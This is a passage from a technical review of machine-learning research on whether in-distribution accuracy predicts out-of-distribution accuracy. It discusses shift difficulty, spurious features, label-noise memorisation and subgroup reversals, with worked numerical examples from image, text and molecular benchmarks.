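| SVIRO | 98.6% | 20.5 | 0.21 | 1.42 | Vertical |
| VLCS | 88.2% | 21.0 | 0.24 | 0.74 | Rising or vertical |
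| OfficeHome | 86.9% | 20.9 | 0.24 | 0.71 | Rising |
| PACS | 96.7% | 29.9 | 0.31 | 1.41 | Rising or vertical |
| DomainNet | 68.4% | 38.7 | 0.57 | 1.01 | Rising |
| Terra Incognita | 87.3% | 53.3 | 0.61 | 1.56 | Flat or cloud |

FMoW and Camelyon17 both have a normalised gap of 0.14, but FMoW shows a clear rising line and Camelyon17 a vertical one. OfficeHome (0.24) and SVIRO (0.21) differ in the same way. Near the hard end, DomainNet has a gap of 0.57 and usually a clear trend, while Terra Incognita has a gap of 0.61 and no trend. ID accuracy also predicts OOD error better on DomainNet than on Camelyon17, even though DomainNet's shifts are far harder by this measure. A developer could therefore not have predicted the pattern from the normalised gap.

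Two of these three matches also hold for DenseNet169. Its gap is 0.14 on both FMoW and Camelyon17, 0.65 on DomainNet, and 0.66 on Terra Incognita. The third match is looser, with gaps of 0.36 on OfficeHome and 0.24 on SVIRO.

Measuring difficulty on the probit scale weakens this argument, however. The task without a rising line then has the larger drop in all three comparisons (1.00 against 0.19, 1.42 against 0.71, and 1.56 against 1.01). Across the whole table, the five tasks that usually show a rising line have probit drops of at most 1.01, and the three that never or almost never do have drops of at least 1.00. Correcting for chance also separates FMoW from Camelyon17. DeiT loses 14% of its advantage over random guessing on FMoW but 28% on Camelyon17.

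So a test based on probit drops might have found that harder shifts are less predictable. Part of that association would come from ID accuracy, because ID accuracies close to 100% tend to produce both vertical lines and large probit drops. DomainNet and Camelyon17 have almost identical probit drops but show different patterns, so difficulty doesn't fully determine the pattern by this measure either. Anyone who tries several measures after seeing the patterns is also likely to find one that fits. The probit figures don't establish a trend, but they are a reason to repeat the test with other measures.

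### How much ten tasks can show

Wenzel and colleagues found no pattern, but they had too few data points to show that predictive power is independent of difficulty. Because they calculated difficulty for whole tasks, their 172 dataset pairs give only ten points per metric. A correlation between difficulty and predictive power would then have to be above about 0.63, or below about −0.63, to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.5, which would matter a great deal in practice, a study of this size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

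The ten points are also imprecise, especially the four that each come from a single dataset pair, which makes a real trend harder to see.

Averaging also hides differences within tasks. DomainNet has both the rising line for clip art and sketches and the flat line for infographics and quick drawings, but the test uses only one average difficulty and one average correlation for the whole task. It would be more informative to calculate the gap for each of the 172 pairs and compare pairs within the same task. The pairs overlap, but this comparison would at least hold the classes and the general type of image fixed.

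In the published test, other properties of the task change along with its difficulty. DomainNet and Terra Incognita also differ in number of classes, kind of shift, number of training images and the spread of models' ID accuracies. Any of these differences could strengthen or weaken the correlation and mask an effect of difficulty.

Difficulty must matter at the extreme. If a shift is so hard that every model performs at chance, the remaining differences in OOD accuracy are sampling error, which no ID metric can predict. The flat line in DomainNet is close to this case. At most, then, the test could support the claim that difficulty makes little difference among shifts where models still transfer something useful to the OOD data.

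### Varying the difficulty on the same data

Fooladi and colleagues came closer to the more informative version by creating easy and hard shifts from the same eight sets of molecules. They trained 14 kinds of model, including random forests and graph neural networks, and measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random active molecule higher than a random inactive one. The easiest of their ten splits kept all molecules with the same core structure, or scaffold, on the same side of the split. Most scaffolds in these datasets belong to only one or two molecules, so the split was nearly random, and ROC-AUC typically fell by only 0.01 to 0.04. Pearson's correlation between ID and OOD performance was about 0.9 on this split. It was only about 0.4 on the splits that hold out clusters of similar molecules, which include the hardest splits.

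This is the clearest evidence here that harder shifts can weaken the relation. It doesn't isolate difficulty, because changing the splitting method changes which molecules are new and how they differ, as well as how much performance falls. The same method could also be hard on one dataset and easy on another. The split that leaves no close relatives of the test molecules in the training data lowered average ROC-AUC by 0.22 on a dataset about a heart-related side effect but raised it by 0.08 on one about a liver enzyme.

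*ChemTorch*, a software framework for predicting properties of chemical reactions, provides a counterexample. In its tests, four models ranked in the same order on a random split and on several OOD splits, such as larger molecules or new types of reaction. But a stable order is much more likely among four models, which may differ widely in quality, than among hundreds of similar ones.

Results are also mixed for methods that predict OOD accuracy from unlabelled OOD data. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten of these methods in *ODP-Bench*. One method, which scores a model by how often it gives the same answer to slightly altered copies of an image, ranked models less accurately as corruptions became more severe. But nine of the ten methods ranked models well on NICO++, where the shift in image backgrounds is strong, with a Spearman correlation above 0.7. Only four did so on the first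 CIFAR-10 rebuild, a much milder shift. These methods use information from the OOD inputs, so their results don't show how well ID error would have predicted OOD accuracy.

In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a single language model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from its accuracy on familiar ones.

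| What was forecast | R² | Average error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of familiar subtasks | 0.91 | 3.1 points |
| New subtasks | 0.68 | 6.2 points |
| New tasks | 0.38 | 9.4 points |
| New categories of task | 0.15 | 12.8 points |

Forecasts got steadily worse as the tasks became less familiar, although the last row covers only seven categories. This comparison is across tasks for one model, whereas Wenzel and colleagues compared many models on one dataset pair at a time. Both results can hold, because a developer may be unable to predict a model's accuracy on a distant task and still have reason to expect the model with the lower ID error to do better.

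## Whether the size or the kind of shift decides

Wenzel and colleagues found no clear link between a shift's difficulty and how well ID error predicts OOD error, but other researchers expect one. If larger shifts weaken the relation, a hospital whose slides look very different from the training slides should trust ID accuracy less. If the kind of shift matters more, the hospital also needs to know in what way its slides differ.

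### An ordering by size

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, arrange the patterns from Wenzel and colleagues' plots by the size of shift likely to produce them:

- Small shifts, such as the one from ImageNet to its rebuilt test set, give a rising line.
- Larger shifts break the trend. The models form a vertical line, a cloud or even a falling line.
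- Extreme shifts flatten the line or reverse it, because almost nothing the models learned still helps.

Teney and colleagues argue that larger shifts make more features spurious. A classifier learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, which may include a stain colour that happened to be common on tumour slides. If few such features mislead on the new data, the model with higher ID accuracy usually has higher OOD accuracy too, but if many do, ID accuracy no longer shows whether a model relies on the features that still work. For a simple linear model, they prove that using one more spurious feature can lower ID loss and raise OOD loss.

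They also find some support in other researchers' results. On three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the shifts were severe, ID and OOD scores moved in opposite directions. In the same researchers' question-answering experiments, where the shifts were milder, the scores rose together. But the two tasks differ in more than the size of the shift, because training data for the sentence task are known to contain shortcuts that let a model guess the answer.

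Teney and colleagues call their ordering "rather informal" and don't measure the size of any shift. This matters because size can mean different things. For example, they count adversarial attacks as extreme shifts, although such attacks usually change an image very little and are extreme only in their effect on the model. If we judge size by that effect, the ordering becomes partly true by definition. Teney and colleagues also accept that nobody can know in advance where a task falls in the ordering. They suggest developing it along two axes: how much the data contain new kinds of input, and how much the link between features and labels changes.

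The ranking of classifiers may change under a shift when some rely on a spurious feature more than others, so the number of spurious features also isn't enough to predict whether the ranking will hold. If every classifier relies equally on stain colour, for example, a new stain makes them all worse but may not change their order.

### Lower, flatter and more scattered

In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, a classifier's OOD accuracy is its ID accuracy times a slope, plus some scatter, with both accuracies on the probit scale. In real data, the line relating the two can also sit lower without changing slope, as on the first CIFAR-10 rebuild. A shift can therefore be harder in several ways, which affect the ranking of classifiers differently.

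Suppose a group of models has an average ID accuracy of 95%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 probit units. The table shows three shifts that each lower the average model's accuracy to 80%. For the last column, we assume an OOD test set of 400 independent examples, which adds a sampling error of about 2 points, or 0.07 probit units.

| Shift | Slope | Scatter (probit units) | r with exact accuracies | r with 400 OOD examples |
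|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower line | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.94 |
| Flatter line | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| More scatter | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

All three shifts lower accuracy by the same amount. A flatter line brings the models' OOD accuracies closer together, although any line with a positive slope keeps the models in the same order. In the second row, the OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points, so sampling error hides most of the differences between models. The measured correlation is therefore lower than in the third row, even though the true correlation is higher.

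More labelled data would help to tell the two cases apart. With 10,000 OOD examples, the correlation rises to 0.85 for the flatter line but stays near 0.71 for the scattered models. A hospital that chooses the wrong model on the flatter line loses a point or two of accuracy. It can lose much more among the scattered models, because their OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of about 8 points.

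The Gaussian model also shows why the amount of accuracy lost can be a poor predictor of scatter. The scatter comes from moving the class means in a random direction, which helps some classifiers and hurts others. If the classifiers differ enough, these effects mostly cancel out, so the shift reorders the classifiers without lowering their average accuracy much.

### Two kinds of noise

Miller and colleagues tested the effect of the kind of shift by adding two types of noise to CIFAR-10 images, in similar amounts. Isotropic noise changes every pixel independently and by the same typical amount. Covariance-matched noise has the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 images. Since neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, this noise is mostly broad, smooth blotches. For the same models, R² was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with covariance-matched noise.

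They had expected this from a version of their Gaussian model in which the data vary more in some directions than in others. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs within a class. A linear classifier with weights θ then has

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)

Isotropic noise with variance v adds v‖θ‖² under the square root. This term is large relative to θᵀΣθ for classifiers that rely on directions where the data vary little, so the noise hurts them more. Matched noise replaces Σ with (1 + c)Σ, where c sets the amount of noise. This divides every classifier's probit accuracy by the same √(1 + c), so they all stay on one line.

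Two invented classifiers illustrate the difference. The first uses only a broad feature, such as overall shape, with a class mean of 3 and a variance of 4. The second uses only a fine feature, such as texture, with a class mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.25. The table gives their accuracies as we add more noise. Within each row, both kinds of noise have the same total amount.

| Noise variance per feature | Isotropic: broad | Isotropic: fine | Matched: broad | Matched: fine |
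|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 96.4% | 93.3% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 93.1% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 79.0% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 85.6% | 66.9% | 81.2% | 85.5% |

The fine classifier stays ahead under any amount of matched noise, but it falls behind under isotropic noise once the variance passes about 0.12. So the amount of noise matters only for the kind that affects the two classifiers differently. For the same reason, Miller and colleagues find that ridge regularisation, a training penalty on large weights, makes classifiers more robust to isotropic noise in this setting.

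The experiment on real images shows that the amount by which the images change isn't enough to predict the correlation. It does not quite hold difficulty fixed, though, because equal amounts of noise can reduce accuracy by different amounts. In the third row of the table, the two classifiers lose about 10 points on average with isotropic noise and about 4 with matched noise.

Results for other corruptions also vary by type. CIFAR-10-C, the collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, contains 19 types at five levels of severity. Eight types, including fog, snow and defocus blur, showed clear linear trends, with R² of about 0.94 or higher. Every corruption that Miller and colleagues compared had a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, though they leave the reason open. They calculated R² for each type, not each severity, so these results don't show whether the trend weakens as a corruption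 becomes more severe.

Three other CIFAR-10 test sets allow a rough comparison of easier and harder shifts of a similar kind, since all three contain ordinary photographs of the same ten classes. In Şimşek and colleagues' experiments, networks lost about twice as much accuracy on CINIC-10 as on the two rebuilt test sets, yet Miller and colleagues found an R² above 0.99 on all three.

### Molecules split in different ways

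In the molecular results, the size of the shift seems to matter more than its kind. Fooladi and colleagues attribute the weak correlations on their cluster splits to how hard those splits are. The table shows their correlations by model type, and the average loss of ROC-AUC over the eight datasets. We calculated that average and the last column from their published scores.

| Split | Average loss of ROC-AUC | Reported r | r between dataset averages |
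|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | 0.02 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.99 |
| K-means clusters | 0.06 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Lo-Hi | 0.08 | 0.16 to 0.26 | 0.22 |
| UMAP clusters | 0.11 | about 0.4 | 0.69 |

K-means and UMAP both group similar molecules. The Lo-Hi split leaves no molecules in the training data that are closely similar to the OOD molecules. The correlation generally falls as the loss grows, but the split with the largest loss doesn't have the weakest correlation.

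A larger problem with using these figures as evidence about ranking is that each reported correlation pools all eight datasets. For the three older types of model, such as random forests, it covers 240 points (three models on eight datasets, with ten repetitions). Some datasets are much easier than others, with average ID scores from 0.67 to 0.87 on the scaffold split. A strong pooled correlation may therefore show only that datasets with higher ID scores also have higher OOD scores.

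The last column correlates the eight datasets' average ID scores with their average OOD scores, which removes differences between models. The correlation is still nearly perfect for the scaffold split and very weak for the Lo-Hi split. On Lo-Hi, which datasets are easy changes from ID to OOD, and that change alone is enough to produce a correlation as weak as the reported one, even if the ranking of models stays the same.

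On K-means clusters, ID and OOD scores correlate better when averaged by dataset than as individual points, so variation within each dataset adds scatter. One likely cause is that each repetition holds out different clusters, so the plot mixes shifts of different difficulty. On CYP1A2, a dataset about a liver enzyme, OOD scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 across models and repetitions, compared with 0.03 for ID scores.

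Developers choosing a model need to know how ID and OOD scores correlate within one dataset. For example, when Fooladi and colleagues held out the most distant clusters, the correlation was positive on AMES, a dataset on whether chemicals cause mutations, close to zero on one liver-enzyme dataset and negative on another. The average losses were 0.04, 0.10 and 0.08, respectively. However, the models had similar ID scores, so noise may explain part of the pattern, and they call for tests with more models.

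Two datasets under the Lo-Hi split allow a closer comparison, because the average loss is almost equal: 0.23 for activity against HIV and 0.22 for HERG, a dataset about a heart-related side effect. These are the average ROC-AUC scores for three groups of models:

| Models | HIV, ID | HIV, OOD | HERG, ID | HERG, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
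| Pretrained graph neural networks | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

On HIV, the three groups rank in the same order on ID and OOD data. On HERG, the group with the best ID score has the worst OOD score. Three group averages are not much evidence, and the differences on HERG are small, but the size of the loss clearly doesn't explain why the ranking held on HIV but changed on HERG.

Scaffold splits were mild in these public datasets, but Fooladi and colleagues warn that their finding may not apply to drug companies, which often work with long series of closely related molecules. Researchers can also make much harder splits from public data. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) holds out molecules at the edge of the known structures in six datasets and reports a median error increase of 87% over comparable scaffold splits.

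Comparisons of such results depend on whether the "held-out" score comes from ID or OOD data. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) points out that a standard scaffold split puts unfamiliar scaffolds into both the validation and test sets. The validation data are therefore also OOD, and may rank models well for that reason. To study the ID relation, the paper keeps the test set and randomly redivides the remaining molecules into training and validation sets. Fooladi and colleagues also drew their ID test molecules at random from the ID part of their data.

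*BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of shift by holding out molecules with the rarest values of the property that models had to predict, such as unusually high or low density. Across ten properties, ID and OOD scores had a distance correlation of 0.47. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and also detects curved relations, so it isn't directly comparable with Pearson's r. Models with low ID scores also had low OOD scores, but a high ID score didn't guarantee a high OOD score.

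The pattern varied between properties, even though the data were split by the same method. For the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule, no model did well on OOD data, and a test found no significant relation between ID and OOD scores. This resembles the flat line at the extreme end of Teney and colleagues' ordering. For heat capacity, most models had similar ID scores but very different OOD scores, which is closer to a vertical line.

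Some improvements also appeared only on ID data. Pretraining three chemistry models on large collections of molecules lowered their average ID error by 12% to 35% but didn't significantly lower their OOD error. Antoniuk and colleagues observed that weak models could often group the extreme molecules together but couldn't predict values beyond the training range, a problem that better predictions within that range don't fix.

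For many models that predict chemical reactions, nobody has measured how ID metrics relate to OOD error. *Challenging Reaction Prediction Models to Generalize to Novel Chemistry* notes that researchers often test new models only on ID data. *ChemTorch* is a small exception, in which four reaction models kept the same ranking on every OOD split tested.

### Hard examples and shifted examples

New data can lower accuracy because they contain more of the examples that were already hard in the ID data. Şimşek and colleagues tested how far this explains the drop on the CIFAR-10 rebuilds and CINIC-10. They sorted images into 40 groups by confusion score, which is high when copies of a network are unsure about an image or disagree about it. They then measured a model's ID accuracy in each group and reweighted it by the group's share of the OOD images:

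predicted OOD accuracy = Σᵢ βᵢ × (ID accuracy in group i)

Here βᵢ is the share of OOD images in group i. The method needs no OOD labels. Suppose there are just three groups and two models:

| Group | Share of ID images | Share of OOD images | Model 1 accuracy | Model 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 45% | 97% | 95% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | 80% | 72% |
| Hard | 10% | 25% | 50% | 45% |

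Model 1's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 80.2%, and Model 2's from 85.4% to 75.6%. Because Model 1 is more accurate in every group, no change in the groups' shares could put Model 2 ahead, however hard the shift is.

If Model 2 were better on hard images, a test set with enough of them would reverse the ranking. In their own tests, Şimşek and colleagues found that weaker networks lost accuracy in every confusion group, which helps explain why the ranking stays the same on these datasets. But they also cite work in which larger networks did worse than smaller ones on minority groups in the data.

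Most of the real accuracy drop came from images with high confusion scores. The reweighted accuracies also predicted a linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy, as Miller and colleagues had observed. Of the three sets, the forecasts were best for the first CIFAR-10 rebuild and worst for CINIC-10, which Şimşek and colleagues attribute to wrong labels. Models' accuracies on CINIC-10 still fall close to a line, so ID accuracy can rank models there even though their level of OOD accuracy was hardest to forecast.

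The method does not account for changes within a group. If the new data contain many planes over the sea, which networks confidently mistake for ships, accuracy in the "easy" group falls and the forecast is too high. Such images could also change the ranking of models if some rely on the background more than others.

Real datasets can be both harder and different. *Harder or Different?*, a 2020 paper by Lu and colleagues, examined this in rebuilt test sets. Miller and colleagues say that it agrees with their own tests of ImageNet models on the rebuilt sets, which suggested that the new images are both harder and different. People do about equally well on the old and new images, which suggests that the new ones are harder only for current models.

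The distinction is especially difficult to draw for models trained on huge collections of web data. Outsiders often can't inspect these collections, so they can't measure how far a new image lies from them. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses several models that match images with captions to find OOD images for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The search is for objects that have little to do with the main scene or that appear in an unusual form. An example that all the matching models flag as OOD becomes a candidate for the hard set, and one that only some of them flag becomes a candidate for the simple set. People then check the selection. The final benchmark has about 18,000 hard and 22,000 simple yes-or-no questions.

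Selecting examples by how models respond to them mixes hard examples with shifted ones. It can also lower accuracy by design, as with ImageNet-A. Lin and colleagues therefore add checks that don't depend on models' mistakes. For example, they compared their examples with the training data of open models and found negligible overlap.

A hospital with some labelled slides could apply Şimşek and colleagues' idea by grouping the slides by confusion score and comparing each model's accuracy in each group with its accuracy on ID slides in the same group. If the accuracies match, the hospital's slides probably just include a larger share of hard cases, and a model that is better in every group should still be better on them. If they don't match, especially among slides that are easy for all the models, the hospital should compare the models directly on its own labelled slides.

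## When equally good models diverge, or the better model does worse

Among Miller and colleagues' Camelyon17 models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. This is underspecification, which also produced the vertical lines in Wenzel and colleagues' plots. A tumour classifier might rely on the shape of the cells, or on a stain colour that happened to correlate with tumours at the old hospitals. If both features predict tumours equally well there, nothing in the training favours cell shape.

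Changing only the random seed can change what a model relies on. Teney and colleagues cite an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models that differed only in seed had similar accuracy on MNLI, the dataset they were fine-tuned for, but their accuracy varied widely on HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on shortcuts such as shared words.

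When a task is underspecified, ID accuracy doesn't predict OOD accuracy, so picking the model with the highest ID score is like picking at random. In a worse case, which Teney and colleagues call misspecification, training for ID accuracy conflicts with OOD accuracy, and the model with the highest ID score does worse on the new data.

### A falling trend on Camelyon17

Wenzel and colleagues found no inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in any of their 172 plots. Teney and colleagues suspected that the choice of models had hidden it, so they re-examined Camelyon17. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer from random starting weights. They used ten seeds and one to ten passes through the training data (epochs), which produced 100 classifiers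 per network, or 1,000 in total.

They also trained classifiers to differ from each other on purpose. In each run, 24 copies of the last layer learned side by side and minimised

classification loss + λ × Σ (gᵢ · gⱼ)

where the sum runs over all training images and all pairs of copies, and λ was 10. The vector gᵢ is the gradient of copy i's highest class score with respect to the frozen features. For a linear layer, this gradient is simply the weights for the predicted class, so the second term penalises two copies for relying on the same features in the same way.

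In nearly all of the ten networks, ordinary classifiers with slightly higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy across epochs. This trend is easy to miss because their ID accuracies covered only a narrow range. The diversified classifiers covered a wider range and continued the trend. For some networks, they also showed OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy to a peak before falling.

Small changes to the plot hide this trend. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, they got the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Fixing the number of epochs removes the variation behind the trend, and pooling the networks adds differences in OOD accuracy large enough to hide what is left.

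Selecting models on ID accuracy has a similar effect. Many studies keep only the version of each model with the highest ID accuracy, which discards any model that gave up some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy. The remaining models cover only a narrow range of ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticise one benchmark study for this. The study tuned every method for ID accuracy, got 98% to 99% each time, and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

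The experiment is good evidence that reversals exist, but weaker evidence that they matter to developers. All the classifiers are last layers trained on frozen features, and the clearest trends come from an unusual training method. The trade-off can also be avoided. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods for Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge of the task, beat the classifiers in the experiment on both ID and OOD accuracy.

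They therefore repeated the test with ordinary training methods on five other datasets, recording both scores after every epoch.

| Data | Task | Relation between ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific papers | Identify the field, in a different period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart after their usual backgrounds swap | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments, scored on the worst group | Trade-off when fine-tuning the whole network, minimal when training only the last layer |
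| Yearbook portraits | Classify as male or female, in a different period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records | Predict readmission, in a different period | Mostly positive |

Some of the gap between a run's best ID epoch and its best OOD epoch is due to luck, because chance has usually raised the highest of many noisy scores. But chance alone would not make OOD scores fall steadily as ID scores rise. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common reversals are.

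### How a spurious feature helps and then hurts

An example with two features shows how Teney and colleagues' theorem on adding a spurious feature to a linear model works. Suppose a model predicts y, the amount of tumour in a patch of tissue. The first feature, cell shape, is related to y in the same way everywhere: y = x₁ + e, where e is noise with variance 1. The second, stain colour, is x₂ = y + n, where the noise n has a variance v that depends on the hospital. If the model puts weight w on stain colour and 1 − w on cell shape, its error on a patch is (1 − w)e − wn, so

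mean squared error = (1 − w)² + w²v

Let v be 0.25 at the old hospitals. The table compares a new hospital where stain colour is a little less reliable (v = 0.5) with one where it is much less reliable (v = 4).

| Weight on stain colour | ID error | OOD error, mild shift | OOD error, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
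| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.60 |

Fitting the model to ID data gives w = 0.8. Adding stain colour to cell shape cuts the ID error from 1.00 to 0.20 but raises the OOD error under the severe shift from 1.00 to 2.60. The theorem guarantees such a rise in OOD error if the feature's noise changes enough between the two distributions. Here, v must exceed 1.5, six times its ID value.

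The last column also reproduces the rise and fall on Camelyon17. A little weight on stain colour improves both errors, but beyond that, each improvement on ID data makes the model worse at the new hospital. More data from the old hospitals would not help, because it would only bring w closer to 0.8. Under the mild shift, lower ID error goes with lower OOD error until the last row, even though the models rely on the same feature.

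### Memorised label errors

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reversal that starts with wrong labels in the training data. Large networks can reach 100% training accuracy even when some labels are wrong. If a healthy tissue patch is labelled "tumour", cell shape can't explain the label, so the network has to fit it with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, such as specks in the background. Each nuisance feature gets only a small weight, and on ID data their effects largely cancel out. The effects add up when a shift moves many of these features in an unfavourable direction.

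Suppose a linear classifier labels a patch "tumour" when its score is positive, and it gives one tumour patch a score of 3. It also puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 nuisance features, and a new scanner lowers these features by an average of 0.5. The score then falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, to −2, and the classifier misses the tumour. With only 25 such features, the score would fall by 1.25, to 1.75, and the label would still be correct.

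Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of such an error. If all the nuisance weights are equal, it simplifies to

chance of error ≥ 1 − exp(−(kaδ − s)² / (2ka²σ²))

Here s is the original score, k is the number of nuisance features in use, a is the weight on each, δ is the average shift against the weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the shift in each feature. The bound applies when kaδ is greater than s. If σ = 1, the chance of error in the 100-feature example is at least 86%.

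Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on FMoW-CS, a version of the FMoW satellite images in which Shi and colleagues had created an artificial link between region and correct label. They trained more than 400 networks of different types and widths. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. With label noise added at probability 0.5, and networks trained until they had memorised it, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Among networks trained on the same noisy labels that didn't fully memorise them, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size, the relation was still positive but weaker.

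On Colored MNIST, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance was positive when there was little label noise and became negative only when there was a lot. A few mislabelled slides are therefore unlikely to reverse the ranking of tumour classifiers. Noise as heavy as in the FMoW experiment should be rare in carefully labelled medical data.

More training data can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. This happened in a simulation with one useful feature among 300 and 20% of labels wrong, because the larger training sets also contained more wrong labels to memorise. With clean labels, more data raised both accuracies.

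Sanyal and colleagues found that spurious correlations alone did not reverse the trend, but Teney and colleagues saw it reverse on waterbirds without adding any label noise. The difference may be due to how much the spurious feature changes. In Sanyal and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label only weakens in the OOD data, as in the mild shift above, while in waterbirds the link between bird and background reverses.

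### Reversals hidden inside a dataset

A positive trend across a whole OOD dataset can also conceal a large group of examples on which the trend is negative. Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to search for such groups. They start from a table that records which models classify which OOD examples correctly. For a chosen number of examples S, they look for the subset on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so they give each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimise

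corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. They choose the examples using 60% of the models, tune the search on another 20%, and report the correlation for the remaining 20%.

On Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 photographs but −0.77 on 1,000 selected ones. The selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest look more like the training data, with centred animals in daylight. On chest X-rays, one of the paper's plots shows a correlation of 0.86 overall and −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images. The paper's full results give −0.46 instead of −0.60, and the table below uses the full results.

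| OOD data | Examples selected | r, all examples | r, selected | Spearman, selected | r, same number of hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 35,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.95 | −0.95 | 0.45 |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
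| Terra Incognita | 1,000 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.77 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| VLCS | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |

The reversals are convincing for chest X-rays and CivilComments, where the Pearson and rank correlations are both strongly negative. The rank correlation is weak on Terra Incognita and positive at hospital 5, so a minority of unusual models probably accounts for much of the negative Pearson correlation in both cases.

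The reversal persisted in the held-out models, which suggests that the search didn't merely exploit chance errors of the models it used. This only partly answers the objection that anyone who searches through enough subsets will find a reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the held-out models came from different architecture families. Random subsets of the same size kept nearly the same positive correlation as the full datasets, so the reversal doesn't come from using fewer examples.

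Salaudeen and colleagues also checked whether OODSelect just finds hard examples. For small subsets of the most misclassified examples, the correlation was usually close to zero, so the selected subsets aren't simply the hardest ones. This comparison isn't decisive, though. For the smallest subsets the correlation is exactly zero, presumably because every model gets all of those examples wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate. For somewhat larger subsets of hard examples, the correlation fell as low as −0.44 on chest X-rays and −0.51 at hospital 5. On VLCS, the correlation is only slightly more negative for the selected examples than for the hardest ones.

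Wrong labels in the OOD data could also produce a reversal, since a better model gives the true answer more often and is then marked wrong. If this were the main cause, every kind of model should show the reversal, but vision-language models not trained on these tasks showed positive correlations on the selected examples, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this does not prove such models are robust, because the in-distribution and OOD images may be equally new, or equally familiar, to them.

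A subset's size can make the problem look worse than it is. Adding images that every model gets right shrinks the accuracy gaps between models but hardly changes the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Suppose the best model in distribution scores 20 points lower than the worst on a subset of 5,000 X-rays. Adding 30,000 X-rays that all the models get right would leave the correlation almost the same but reduce the gap to about 3 points.

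A trend that reverses on a subset of the data can also still hold overall. Suppose model A has 80% accuracy on a group of patients where the trend reverses and 95% on everyone else, while model B has 85% on both. Model A is the better choice overall unless the group makes up more than two thirds of the hospital's patients. The hospital would still want to know who is in the group. In the chest X-ray data, models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area.

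Such groups may be hard to find by looking for unusual images. When Salaudeen and colleagues picked the OOD images furthest from the ID images in CLIP's internal representation, the correlations were often positive, and this selection never produced the reversals seen with OODSelect.

### Curved relations between subgroups

Sometimes developers already know which groups to compare. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the nonlinear correlation of ML performance between data subpopulations*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which one group of examples was much more common than another. In a typical case, the majority group made up 90% of the ID data but only half of the OOD data:

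ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

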